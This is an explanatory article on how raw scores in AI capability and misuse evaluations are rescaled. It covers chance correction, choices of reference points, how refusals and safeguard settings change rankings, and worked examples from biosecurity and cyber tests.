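# Baselines and normalisation in AI capability and misuse evaluation curves

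## Raw scores, reference points and normalised curves

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI model and a rule for marking its answers. The raw score is the result in the test's own units, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. To show progress, testers plot many raw scores against the models' release dates or the computing power behind the results, which gives an evaluation curve. They often rescale the scores before publishing the curve, for instance so that random guessing scores zero and a perfect paper scores one. The choice of scale affects how fast progress looks, and some treatments of the data can hide a fall in performance.

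### What the curve plots

Most public curves plot results against model release dates. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, consists largely of such charts. One shows success on apprentice-level cyber tasks (those suited to a person with less than a year's experience) rising from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% for the best models about two years later.

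Developers also plot scores against training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on Reflection's open-weight model Beam, reports that scores across its test suite kept rising as Reflection put more compute into reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI explains that the link between training compute and capability helps it guess which new systems are worth testing.

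A curve can also show a single model's scores at different inference budgets. The inference budget is the amount of computing a model may do while it works on a task, usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised the budget step by step and recorded the score at each level. Models solved around 8% of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

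These axes interact because a curve over release dates has to use some token budget. In one of its 2026 cyber charts, AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task. A common budget makes the comparison fair in one sense, but AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a small common budget understates the newer models' capabilities most. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends comparing generations at matched budgets across a wide range. Giving each new model a larger budget than the last would be worse, because nobody could then tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the extra tokens.

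### What a misuse evaluation is

AISI defines misuse evaluation as "assessing how AI can meaningfully assist actors in causing harm", and its work in this area concentrates on chemistry, biology and cyber offence. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, adds a comparison between what a particular actor can accomplish with the model and what the same actor could accomplish with the tools already available.

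A misuse curve looks just like a capability curve. Much of the underlying knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both ordinary research and harmful ends, and a tester can score answers to biology questions without knowing who will use them. But the claim people want to draw from a misuse score is different and harder to support. CSIS compares two studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a wet-lab trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing a multi-stage procedure. A rising score on written questions is evidence about whether a model helps people write protocols, but only weak evidence about whether it helps them carry out laboratory work.

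Such scores still matter to decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer in that position needs to know how high the latest model scores and whether it really scores higher than the previous one.

### Why evaluators rescale

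Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether 10% is a strong result or a poor one, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) points out in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Nine countries and the European Union pool their testing methods through the network.

Beam's results on two biology tests change order when they are measured against human experts. The model scored 48.5% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and 37.9% on World-Class Biology. The human-expert reference that Reflection gives is 33% for the first test and 14% for the second, so Beam is 15.5 percentage points above the experts on the first and 23.9 points above them on the second.

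Blind guessing on multiple-choice tests earns 50% with two options and 20% with five. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) and *MuseBench* (2026) both give this as their reason for rescaling scores. Other test suites mix tasks whose raw results are in different units. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts all results on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is what a trivial method would achieve and 1 is the best result known to be attainable.

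All of these are the same calculation with different inputs:

z = (s − f) / (h − f)

Here s is the raw score and z is the normalised score. The lower reference f is the raw score that the tester maps to zero, such as chance performance or the first model tested. The upper reference h is the raw score mapped to one, such as a perfect paper, the best known result, or a ceiling that the tester estimates from a fitted curve. A model that does worse than the lower reference gets a negative z, and one that does better than the upper reference gets a z above 1.

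When f is the chance score and h is a perfect score, z is the chance-corrected score, which *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) also uses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with probability f of guessing right. Its expected raw score is then s = k + (1 − k)f, and solving for k gives (s − f)/(1 − f), which is z. Real models can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer, so k is only a rough guide to what a model knows.

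### Six models on one test

In an invented example, a test has 300 questions with four options each. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and human experts score 40%. A developer releases six models in alphabetical order, and a tester runs each once under the same conditions.

| Model | Correct answers | Raw score (%) | Change (points) | Chance-corrected score (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
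| A | 90 | 30 | – | 6.7 | – |
| B | 123 | 41 | +11 | 21.3 | +14.7 |
| C | 165 | 55 | +14 | 40.0 | +18.7 |
| D | 150 | 50 | −5 | 33.3 | −6.7 |
| E | 186 | 62 | +12 | 49.3 | +16.0 |
| F | 180 | 60 | −2 | 46.7 | −2.7 |

The raw score doubles between A and F, from 30% to 60%, while the chance-corrected score rises sevenfold, from 6.7% to 46.7%. Both increases are calculated from the same 1,800 answers, and either could accurately be reported in a headline.

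The series also contains two reversals, which are cases where a later model or a larger budget gets a lower score than an earlier model or a smaller budget on the same test. D scores lower than C, and F scores lower than E. Such drops are common on individual tasks in real data. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Fixed linear rescaling keeps every reversal

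In the table, each fall in the raw column is also a fall in the corrected column. This holds for any data, as long as the tester uses the same f and h for every model and h is greater than f. Take two models with raw scores s₁ and s₂. The difference between their normalised scores is

z₂ − z₁ = (s₂ − f)/(h − f) − (s₁ − f)/(h − f) = (s₂ − s₁)/(h − f)

The lower reference cancels out, leaving the raw change divided by a positive number. This division cannot reverse the sign of a nonzero change or reduce it to zero. The same holds for the difference between any two models, so normalisation also preserves their ranking. In the example, h − f is 0.75, which makes every change a third larger. If the tester sets the experts' 40% to one instead of a perfect score, C gets 2.00 and D gets 1.67, so D is still behind.

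(Some raw results count as better when they are lower, such as an error rate or the time a program takes. Then h lies below f and the formula turns the numbers upside down, so that a faster run gets a higher z. A worse result still gets a worse normalised score.)

Ratios have no such protection. Dividing one normalised score by another gives

z₂/z₁ = (s₂ − f)/(s₁ − f)

and this time h is the term that cancels. The sevenfold gain from A to F depends entirely on where the tester put zero, and it would still be sevenfold with experts as the upper reference. It is also fragile. Had A scored 26%, one point above chance, the corrected gain would have been 35-fold, while the raw gain would have moved only from 2-fold to 2.3-fold. Anyone who quotes a multiple from a chance-corrected chart whose first model was close to guessing is mostly reporting how close to guessing it was.

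The same arithmetic enlarges falls. From C to D the raw score drops by 9% of its value and the corrected score by 17%.

Rescaling can also change how large a drop looks on the chart. On axes that both run from 0 to 100, the corrected line is a third steeper than the raw one. If a tester sets the upper reference far above anything the models reach, the whole curve flattens and a small reversal may become too slight to notice, though it remains in the data. Cropping each vertical axis to the range of its data makes the two charts identical apart from their labels. Error bars scale by the same factor as the scores, so rescaling doesn't change the strength of the statistical evidence for a drop.

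The proof does not cover one common practice, although it may appear to. When questions have different numbers of options, *MuseBench* corrects each question for its own chance level and then averages the results. This is not a linear rescaling of the overall percentage, because replacing a wrong answer with a right one adds 2 to the total on a two-option question and only 1.33 on a four-option question. Suppose a test has 100 questions of each type. One model answers 60 of the two-option and 50 of the four-option questions correctly, which is 55% overall. Its successor answers 70 and 38 correctly, which is 54%. After each question is corrected, the first model scores 26.7% and the successor 28.7%, so the successor now ranks higher. There is a fair case for either ranking, but readers need to know that the tester has changed the weight of the questions as well as the scale.

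### Operations that can remove a reversal

If the raw data contain a reversal and the published line never falls, something other than a fixed linear rescaling has happened in between. These are the usual candidates, with their effect on models A to F:

- References that differ between models: with chance as the lower reference throughout, scoring C against experts at 40% and D against a later panel at 35% gives C a normalised score of 2.0 and D a score of 2.5.
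- Clipping: a cap at the expert score puts every model from B to F at exactly 1, much as *How to train your model organism* (2026) divides a retrained model's accuracy by the original model's and caps the result at 1.
- Percentiles: if no human test-taker scored above 45%, then C, D, E and F all stand above the whole human group and share the top percentile.
- Best-so-far lines, which show the highest score reached by each date: the series becomes 30, 41, 55, 55, 62, 62, and AISI draws step lines of this type in its trends report.
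- Monotone fits, which force a never-falling curve through the points: the closest such line, by least squares, replaces C and D with 52.5% each and E and F with 61% each.
- Omitted models: without D and F the series is 30, 41, 55, 62, and a reader of the chart has no way to tell that two models are missing.

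## Deciding what the raw score is when a model refuses or its safeguards change

Every formula above starts from a raw score, which on a misuse test depends on two decisions by the tester. The first is how to score refusals, since models refuse some of the questions. The second is whether to run the test with the developer's safeguards on or off, such as filters that block a request before it gets an answer. Either decision can change a score by more than the gap between two generations of models, and can change which model ranks higher.

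### Three ways to score a refusal

Suppose a model refuses 35% of the questions on a test and gets 70% of the others right. A tester who counts each refusal as a wrong answer reports 45.5%. A tester who leaves out the refused questions reports 70%, which is the refusal-corrected score. A third tester runs a version of the model with reduced safeguards, so that it attempts nearly every question, and reports its score.

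Counting refusals as zero measures what a user can get by asking the model each question once, if the tester used the same safeguards as the public service. It is a poor guide to what a persistent user could get. Testing with reduced safeguards measures what the model can do, which a developer needs to know when deciding how strong the safeguards have to be. The refusal-corrected score is the model's accuracy on the questions it did not refuse. It measures neither of these directly, but testers use it as a substitute for capability when they have no version with reduced safeguards.

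The three scorings differ only in how they treat one unknown number. Let r be the share of questions refused, a the model's accuracy on the questions it answered, and u the accuracy it would have had on the refused ones. Its score on the whole test, had it tried everything, is

(1 − r)a + ru

Let u be the score a model would get on the questions it refuses, and a its score on the questions it answers. Counting refusals as zero assumes that u is 0, while refusal correction assumes that u equals a. A test with reduced safeguards measures u, or at least most of it.

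A refusal can also come from the filter rather than the model. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, therefore sorts replies to harmful requests into explicit refusals, empty replies and answers. It rates only the answers, on a 100-point scale for practical help. In an invented case, a model receives 200 requests, refuses 40, returns nothing for another 40 and averages 50 points on the remaining 120. Counting all 80 missing answers as zero gives an average of 30, which describes the deployed service. Counting only the 40 explicit refusals as zero, and assuming the empty replies would have averaged 50, gives 40, which comes closer to describing the model without its filter. The average over answers alone is 50. *FUSE* reports this kind of average only alongside the share of requests that got no answer, because the average alone can't distinguish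 a model that almost never complies from one that almost always does.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, tested two checkpoints (saved pre-release versions) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It ran the later one on four question-and-answer tests, two of which Reflection also used for Beam. That checkpoint ranked in the 100th percentile of human experts on all four, but its rank among AI models depends on how one treats the other models' refusals.

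| Test | Checkpoint's score | Checkpoint's refusals | Models with a higher refusal-corrected score (share refused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | none | none |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | none | Opus 4 (over 50%) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 0.1% | Opus 4 (over 90%), GPT-5.4 (35%) |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 (about 16% each) |

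On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat the checkpoint only after their scores are corrected for refusals. If refusals count as zero, Opus 4 scores below 10% because it refuses more than 90% of the questions. GPT-5.4 could score at most 65%, and it would have to get 99.5% of the questions it answers right to match the checkpoint. The checkpoint therefore almost certainly ranks first when refusals count as zero and third after the correction.

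Opus 4's corrected score on this test is also based on less than a tenth of the questions. On its charts, SecureBio uses a semi-transparent marker for a model that refused more than 25% of a test, and adds a warning sign if the model refused more than 90%. This is sensible because it keeps the corrected score on the chart while showing that it deserves less trust.

The refusal rates come from different set-ups. The checkpoints ran without the biological content filter that normally screens requests at the API, the interface through which outside software reaches a model, but the earlier models were not exempt. GPT-5.4's 35% may therefore include requests that a filter blocked, while the checkpoint's 0.1% cannot. SecureBio draws the same conclusion about its separate refusal test. The checkpoint refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 on that test, but GPT-5.4's figure included the filters,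 so the comparison cannot show how the released GPT-5.5 would behave. The 64.7% figure also does not measure what the public could obtain from GPT-5.5 with its filters on.

### A fall that depends on the scoring

World Class Bio has 96 open questions on rare, expert-level biology. Refusal rates are lower here, and no marker is faded at 16%, but whether scores rise or fall between OpenAI's models still depends on how refusals are scored. The first two columns below come from SecureBio. The other two are calculated from them, assuming that refused questions scored zero and that the checkpoint's 53.2% excludes its refusals.

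| Model | Share refused | Refusal-corrected score | Refusals as zero | Possible score on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | about 16% | 56.2% | 47.2% | 47.2–63.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 16% | 63.2% | 53.1% | 53.1–69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 16% | 57.2% | 48.0% | 48.0–64.0% |
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint | 4.9% | 53.2% | 50.6% | 50.6–55.5% |

The corrected scores for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and the GPT-5.5 checkpoint are 56.2%, 57.2% and 53.2%, a drop of four points at the last step. When refusals count as zero, the scores rise at each step, from 47.2% to 48.0% to 50.6%. If the checkpoint's 53.2% already counts refusals as zero, its corrected score is 55.9%, and it still falls below GPT-5.4 on corrected scores and above it when refusals count as zero.

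No later rescaling can settle which of these happened, since a fixed linear normalisation keeps whichever direction the tester's choice of scoring produced.

### Bounds on a refusal-corrected score

The last column of the table comes from asking how wrong a corrected score could be. The unknown u cannot be less than 0 or more than 1, so the score on the full test must lie between

(1 − r)a and (1 − r)a + r

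The model that refuses 35% and gets 70% of the rest right could therefore have a true score anywhere from 45.5% to 80.5%. The range is always as wide as the refusal rate. A rival that scores 64.7% with no refusals falls inside it, so the data do not determine which model is better. (On a test with four options per question, a tester could reasonably assume that the model would at least guess. This lifts the bottom of the range to about 54%, still below 64.7%.)

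GPT-5.4 is in the same position on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Its corrected score is above the checkpoint's 64.7%, so the top of its range is above 77%. The bottom is below 64.7% unless it got at least 99.5% of its answered questions right. Its lead after correction relies on the assumption that it would have done as well on the refused third of the test as on the rest.

Evaluators who score only the questions a model answers are assuming that those questions are a fair sample of the test. That assumption needs a reason, because models refuse the questions that look most dangerous. Those may be harder than the rest because they are more specialised, or easier because the underlying facts are in textbooks. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias.

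Corrected scores can mislead when the refused questions are harder than the rest. Suppose the rival that scored 64.7% overall got 75% right on the questions the refusing model answered and about 46% on those it refused. On the shared questions, the rival leads by 75% to 70%. Yet a chart of corrected scores shows it behind, at 64.7% against 70%, because only its score includes the harder questions. A tester who has the question-by-question results can check for this by scoring both models on only the questions that both answered. That comparison is fair for those questions, but it doesn't show how the refusing model would do on the others.

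Another useful check is to calculate what accuracy on the refused questions would change the ranking. The model with a corrected score of 70% would tie with the rival at 64.7% if it got 55% of the refused questions right. That is a plausible 15 points below its accuracy on the questions it answered. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.4 would tie with the checkpoint's 53.2% only if its accuracy dropped from 57% on the questions it answered to about 32% on those it refused. This could happen, but it would require a much bigger difference in difficulty, so the corrected fall from GPT-5.4 to the checkpoint is better supported than the 16-point range alone suggests.

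Ordinary error bars don't account for any of this. SecureBio reports a corrected score of 57.2% ± 1.0 for GPT-5.4 on World Class Bio. More repetitions would shrink the ±1.0, but they would not narrow the 16-point gap if the model refuses the same questions every time.

### Refusals that still earn points

So far, the model has either answered or refused each question. In longer tasks, where a model works through several steps with software tools, one run can contain both a refusal and a useful answer.

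SecureBio ran into this problem on ABC-Bench, a set of three such tasks. The checkpoint wholly or partly refused 23% of the runs on one task, but in most of those runs it still submitted a partly correct answer. SecureBio charts the results both ways, with refusals scored as zero and with refused runs left out, so neither average includes credit for the partly correct answers.

On ABLE, a second set with nine tasks, the raw accuracy does include points earned after a refusal. On several tasks it was higher than the share of runs without a refusal, which could not happen if every run with a refusal scored zero. On one task every run contained a refusal statement, yet the raw accuracy was above zero. That task had no refusal-corrected score because excluding runs with refusals left none to average.

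Here the points as earned are the better measure of what users can obtain, and counting refusals as zero understates it. The bottom of the range in the previous section would also have to rise to the score earned. The result also depends on how the tester detects a refusal. *FUSE* counts a reply as a refusal if its first 500 characters contain a stock refusal phrase, whatever comes after it. This rule makes the classification repeatable but misses the kind of help that SecureBio found.

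### Testing with safeguards reduced

The surest way to learn u is to get the model to attempt the questions. Outside testers usually need the developer's help for this, as with the GPT-5.5 checkpoints. A checkpoint with reduced safeguards may still refuse. The GPT-5.5 checkpoints had no content filter but kept the model's trained tendency to refuse, and they refused so often on most ABLE tasks that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the remaining runs.

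Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its score with reduced safeguards is also closer to what a determined user could obtain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports scores for versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, that OpenAI had trained to show as much capability as possible. In aggregate, these versions still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models.

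Comparisons between open and closed models can depend on whether the closed models' safeguards are on. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a cyber test built on 41 software vulnerabilities, well behind the best closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the institutes had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure maximum capability, so the gap does not describe those models as customers ordinarily get them. That was the right choice for measuring how far behind open-weight developers are. Comparing how much each model would help an ordinary user with an attack would require the closed models' scores with safeguards on, which might be much lower.

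### One hacking score, a fall and a rise

Some safeguards change what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. Moonshot AI released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, the later stages of training that build on an existing model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot found hacking ability rose steadily as it scaled up this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

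*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's scores on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The scores cover the released K3.1 Pro, a version trained without the cut to its hacking skills, and two other models. The released version scored 81.0%, and the change looks very different depending on which of the other scores it is compared with.

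| Compared with | Its score | Released K3.1 Pro is |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

(K3's 33.3% here and its 32% on ExploitBench are close only by coincidence, since the tests are different.)

The first comparison measures the effect of the safeguard. Without the removal, the extra training would have added 57.2 points to K3's score, so the removal took away about a sixth of the gain. The comparison with K3 measures what changed for people who use Moonshot's open models. The hacking ability available to them more than doubled. A headline saying Moonshot "cut" its model's hacking skills accurately describes the safeguard's effect but could easily mislead readers about that increase.

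According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, Moonshot does not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's figures, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model, but the filtered version does not. The 9.5-point difference therefore matters to Moonshot's stated aim, although a score of 81% is still high.

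On a chart of released models, the line rises from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The 90.5% result came from a version that Moonshot did not release, so the fall from it reflects a training choice, not a reversal between successive releases. A tester could still plot that result as a separate, labelled point.

The scoring rule also affects the size of the fall. Maier reports that a task counted as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, 90.5% within three attempts would mean success on about 54% of single attempts, and 81% would mean about 42%. The removal would then have cut single-attempt success by more than a fifth, compared with a tenth for the published score. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how a generous rule can make a safeguard look weaker when scores are near 100%.

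Correcting for refusals cannot recover this kind of loss. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, but K3.1 Pro scored lower because it never received some training. The 81% is therefore a capability score for the model as released, and the 90.5% is for a different model. People who download the weights can train the model further, so they may be able to raise its score above 81%.

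### Safeguards that change between test dates

A closed model's behaviour can change after release because its developer can change the filters around it at any time, even though its weights may well stay the same. Release-date charts don't show these changes because they give each model one fixed position.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models on 542 prompts written by experts. A model that serves the general public should refuse 398 of these prompts and answer the other 144. Refusals on the first group ranged from under 10% to almost 100% across the models. During the three months SecureBio spent finishing the evaluation and writing it up, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals on that group rose by almost 30% because Google had introduced refusals at the API level. It still answered the harmless prompts as often as before. Over the same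 period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer of the dangerous prompts, while Claude Opus 4.8's refusals barely changed.

Changes of this size can create a reversal on a misuse curve, or conceal one. In an invented example, model X is right on 60% of the questions it answers. In January it refuses 10% of the test, so it scores 54% when refusals count as zero. In March the developer adds a filter that raises refusals to 40%. In April a tester runs the successor, model Y, behind the same filter, and it also refuses 40%. Y is right on 65% of the questions it answers, but it scores only 39%.

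A chart that uses X's January result shows a fall of 15 points from X to Y. If the tester reruns X in April, X scores 36% and the chart shows a rise of 3 points. The refusal-corrected scores show a rise of 5 points on either date, provided the filter does not change the mix of questions too much.

The score users could obtain did fall from 54%, but it fell in March, when the filter arrived, and it fell for X as well as its successor. A curve of what users can obtain should therefore plot scores by test date, with the same models tested repeatedly. A capability curve can use release dates if the tester reduces every model's safeguards to the same degree. If the tester reduces them only for the newest model, as with the GPT-5.5 checkpoints, part of any rise may come from the missing filter.

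## Choosing the lower and upper reference points

To rescale raw scores, a tester has to choose which score becomes zero and which becomes one. The choice affects how large a rise looks, what zero and one mean, and how much the test counts in an average with other tests. If both references stay the same for every model, the choice cannot turn a rise on a single test into a fall.

### Where to put zero

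A lower reference of zero needs no assumptions, and it makes the normalised score a share of the upper reference. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) uses this scale for methods that search for better solutions to a problem, dividing the value a method achieves by a reference value from earlier published work. But serious attempts may never score near zero. If a crude solution already reaches 90% of the reference, all the progress happens in the top tenth of the scale, and a method that closes half the remaining gap moves only from 0.90 to 0.95.

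Setting the lower reference point at chance removes the points that guessing earns on a multiple-choice test. But a model can beat chance without seeing the question, because the options can give the answer away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, it scored 41%, where chance is 10%.

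A raw score of 60% on MMLU-Pro becomes 56% when corrected for chance. It becomes 32% if the lower reference is 41%, which is what Chandak and colleagues' model scored from the answer options alone. That reference is too harsh for general use, because they trained the model specifically to answer without seeing the question. Without that training, the same model scored 23% from the options. They also note that a model that sees the question does not necessarily use such shortcuts. A chart could show the 41% as a second line, so that readers see how much of a score might come from the options.

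Test designers can also make guessing rarely succeed, so that little needs to be subtracted for chance. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025), a visual test for models that accept images, turns some five-option questions into five yes/no questions and gives credit only if the model gets all five right. This lowers the success rate of guessing from 20% to about 3%. It also makes the test harder. A model that is right on 90% of the yes/no questions, with independent errors, would earn credit on only 59% of the items, so scores from before and after the change don't belong on the same curve.

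Many tasks have no options to guess from, so testers use the result of a trivial method as the lower reference point. For such tasks, Wang and colleagues use a default recipe, which they fix when they build the task. A trivial method can score higher than expected. In *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026), a test of building whole software packages, an empty package scores above zero on 87 of 522 tasks.

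The tester decides how trivial a method to use as the lower reference point. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, asked 16 AI agents to speed up 32 scientific programs and scored the share of running time each agent saved. When they measured savings from versions with better configuration settings, instead of from the programs as supplied, every agent's score fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points. This effect is small, but it would be larger on a test whose supplied programs had a flaw that any engineer would fix first.

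The first model tested is a convenient lower reference because every curve has one, and it works well for measuring how much models have improved since the test came out. But the zero point then depends on when the test came out and which models its creators happened to try, and it doesn't indicate a level of ability. In the running example, model A would score zero with 90 correct answers. The scores also can't show how many times better a later model is than the first, because that would require dividing by zero.

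### Where to put one

A perfect score is the simplest upper reference. Nobody has to estimate it, and no later model can exceed it. But it may be unreachable, because tests contain faulty questions. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 18 of the 300 questions in the running example. A model that answered every question correctly would then score 94%.

Using 94% instead of 100% as the upper reference point makes little difference to model F, whose chance-corrected score rises from 46.7% to 50.7%, but it matters more near the top of the scale. A later model with a raw score of 90% would get 86.7% with the 100% reference point and 94.2% with the 94% one, so the remaining gap would shrink from 13.3 points to 5.8. At this stage, readers most want to know whether progress is limited by the models' ability or by a lack of sound questions left in the test.

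The best attainable score is therefore the better reference for a nearly finished test, if someone has checked the questions. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model tests in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and observed that reliable estimates of a test's ceiling are rarely available. An audit can also help detect other problems, because a model that scores well above the audited ceiling may have memorised the faulty answer key, or the auditors may have thrown out good questions.

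Without such estimates, Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score in place of the ceiling. This score is available for every test, but it depends on the models tested so far and may be well below what the test allows. On LiveBench, the top models clustered around 79%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* treats this as a sign that the models had stalled before finishing the task. A chart that sets the highest observed score to 1 would instead show LiveBench as complete.

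In a few fields, physics sets the upper reference point. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) tests how fast models can make programs run on graphics chips. It gives a score of 1 for reaching the hardware's speed limit, which future models cannot change. The lower reference point is unusual because the baseline program scores 0.5 rather than 0. The same saving in time also raises the score more when the program is already close to the limit, so a score of 0.75 does not mean half of the possible saving.

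The same six models look quite different under these choices. All the normalised scores below are percentages, and the record is model E's 62%.

| Model | Raw score (%) | Chance to 100% | Chance to 94% | First model to 100% | First model to record | Zero to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 48.4 |
| B | 41 | 21.3 | 23.2 | 15.7 | 34.4 | 66.1 |
| C | 55 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 35.7 | 78.1 | 88.7 |
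| D | 50 | 33.3 | 36.2 | 28.6 | 62.5 | 80.6 |
| E | 62 | 49.3 | 53.6 | 45.7 | 100 | 100 |
| F | 60 | 46.7 | 50.7 | 42.9 | 93.8 | 96.8 |

Model F is 43% of the way from the lower to the upper reference point on one scale and 97% on another. Scores fall from Model C to Model D on every scale, by 6.7 to 15.6 points.

### References taken from a benchmark's history

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to put thousands of tests on one scale. They had collected results for 3,765 benchmarks (standard tests that many research groups use) in computer vision and language processing. They argued that the lower reference point should ideally come from a trivially simple algorithm and the upper one from a gold standard such as expert curators. Nobody had gathered such figures for most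 of the benchmarks, so they took both points from the results themselves.

They kept only results that set a new record. With A as the first result, M as the last and highest, and Rᵢ as the i-th record, the relative improvement at each step is

rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A)

In the running example, the records are 30, 41, 55 and 62, so the steps are 34%, 44% and 22% of the total rise. Models D and F drop out. No step can be negative, so this method cannot show a reversal.

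The steps also add up to 100% on every benchmark, because the numerators always sum to M − A. A test on which models went from 90% to 91% has the same total as one on which they went from 10% to 91%. That was acceptable for Ott and colleagues, who wanted to see when bursts of progress came in different fields, but it means the method can't show which field progressed most.

Later results change the size of earlier steps. If a model G scored 94%, model B's step would shrink from 34% to 17%, even though nobody had retested B. Missing results also affect the steps. A missing record in the middle of a series merges two steps into one, and a missing first or last record changes the size of every step. Ott and colleagues estimated that their source, the website Papers With Code, held only about a third of all published record results.

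### The first system at −100 and humans at 0

*Dynabench* (2021) charted progress on popular benchmarks with initial performance at −1 and human performance at 0. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* updated the figure in 2023, and Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) uses those data with the starting point at −100. With X as the result, S as the starting score and H as the human score, the scale is

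z = 100 × (X − H) / |S − H|

As long as the first system scores below humans, this is the basic formula with the first system as the lower reference and humans as the upper one, with one subtracted and the result multiplied by 100. The scale is fixed and linear, so it keeps every reversal.

In the running example, A starts at 30% and the experts score 40%. Because this initial gap is only 10 points, each raw point equals 10 units on the chart, and the six models' normalised scores are −100, +10, +150, +100, +220 and +200. The chart places E above human level by more than twice the initial gap, although E still gets 38% of the questions wrong.

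A smaller gap between A and the experts would inflate this further. If A had scored 38%, each raw point would be worth 50 units and E would be at +1,100. If A had scored 30% and the experts 70%, each raw point would be worth 2.5 units and E would be at −20. The raw scores from B to F are the same in all three cases.

The starting point also depends partly on which systems a benchmark's creators happened to test. Contextual AI used the best baseline in the paper that introduced each benchmark, so a benchmark whose creators tried a strong system starts with a small gap and gets a steep curve. The slope is the yearly raw gain divided by the initial gap, so a steep line may reflect a large gain or a small initial gap. This complicates Contextual AI's comparison of the steepness of older and newer curves on this chart. The date on which a curve crosses zero is safer to compare, since it depends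 on the human score and not on the starting point.

Because the formula uses an absolute value, a first system that already beats humans is plotted at +100. If the first system equals humans, the formula divides by zero. If the raw result is an error rate, where lower is better, the chart-maker has to reverse its sign first. Otherwise, a first system that is worse than humans appears above the human line.

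### References that move

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, while developing Beam, Reflection set the lower reference on each test to the score of a model it wanted to meet or exceed, and the upper reference to the score of a stronger model that served as the current target. Zero on this scale can therefore be a good result, since it means matching the first model. Reflection left values below zero and above one unchanged.

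This scale works well for a team deciding which version of its own model is better, but poorly for tracking progress over time, because Reflection replaced the upper reference with stronger models during development. According to the report, aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they use the same set of references.

For example, with a lower reference of zero, an old model might score 50 against an upper reference of 60, and a new model 55 against an updated upper reference of 75.

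| Sequence | Raw change | Normalised scores | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 against 60, then 55 against 75 | +5 | 0.83, then 0.73 | −0.10 |
| 55 against 75, then 50 against 60 | −5 | 0.73, then 0.83 | +0.10 |

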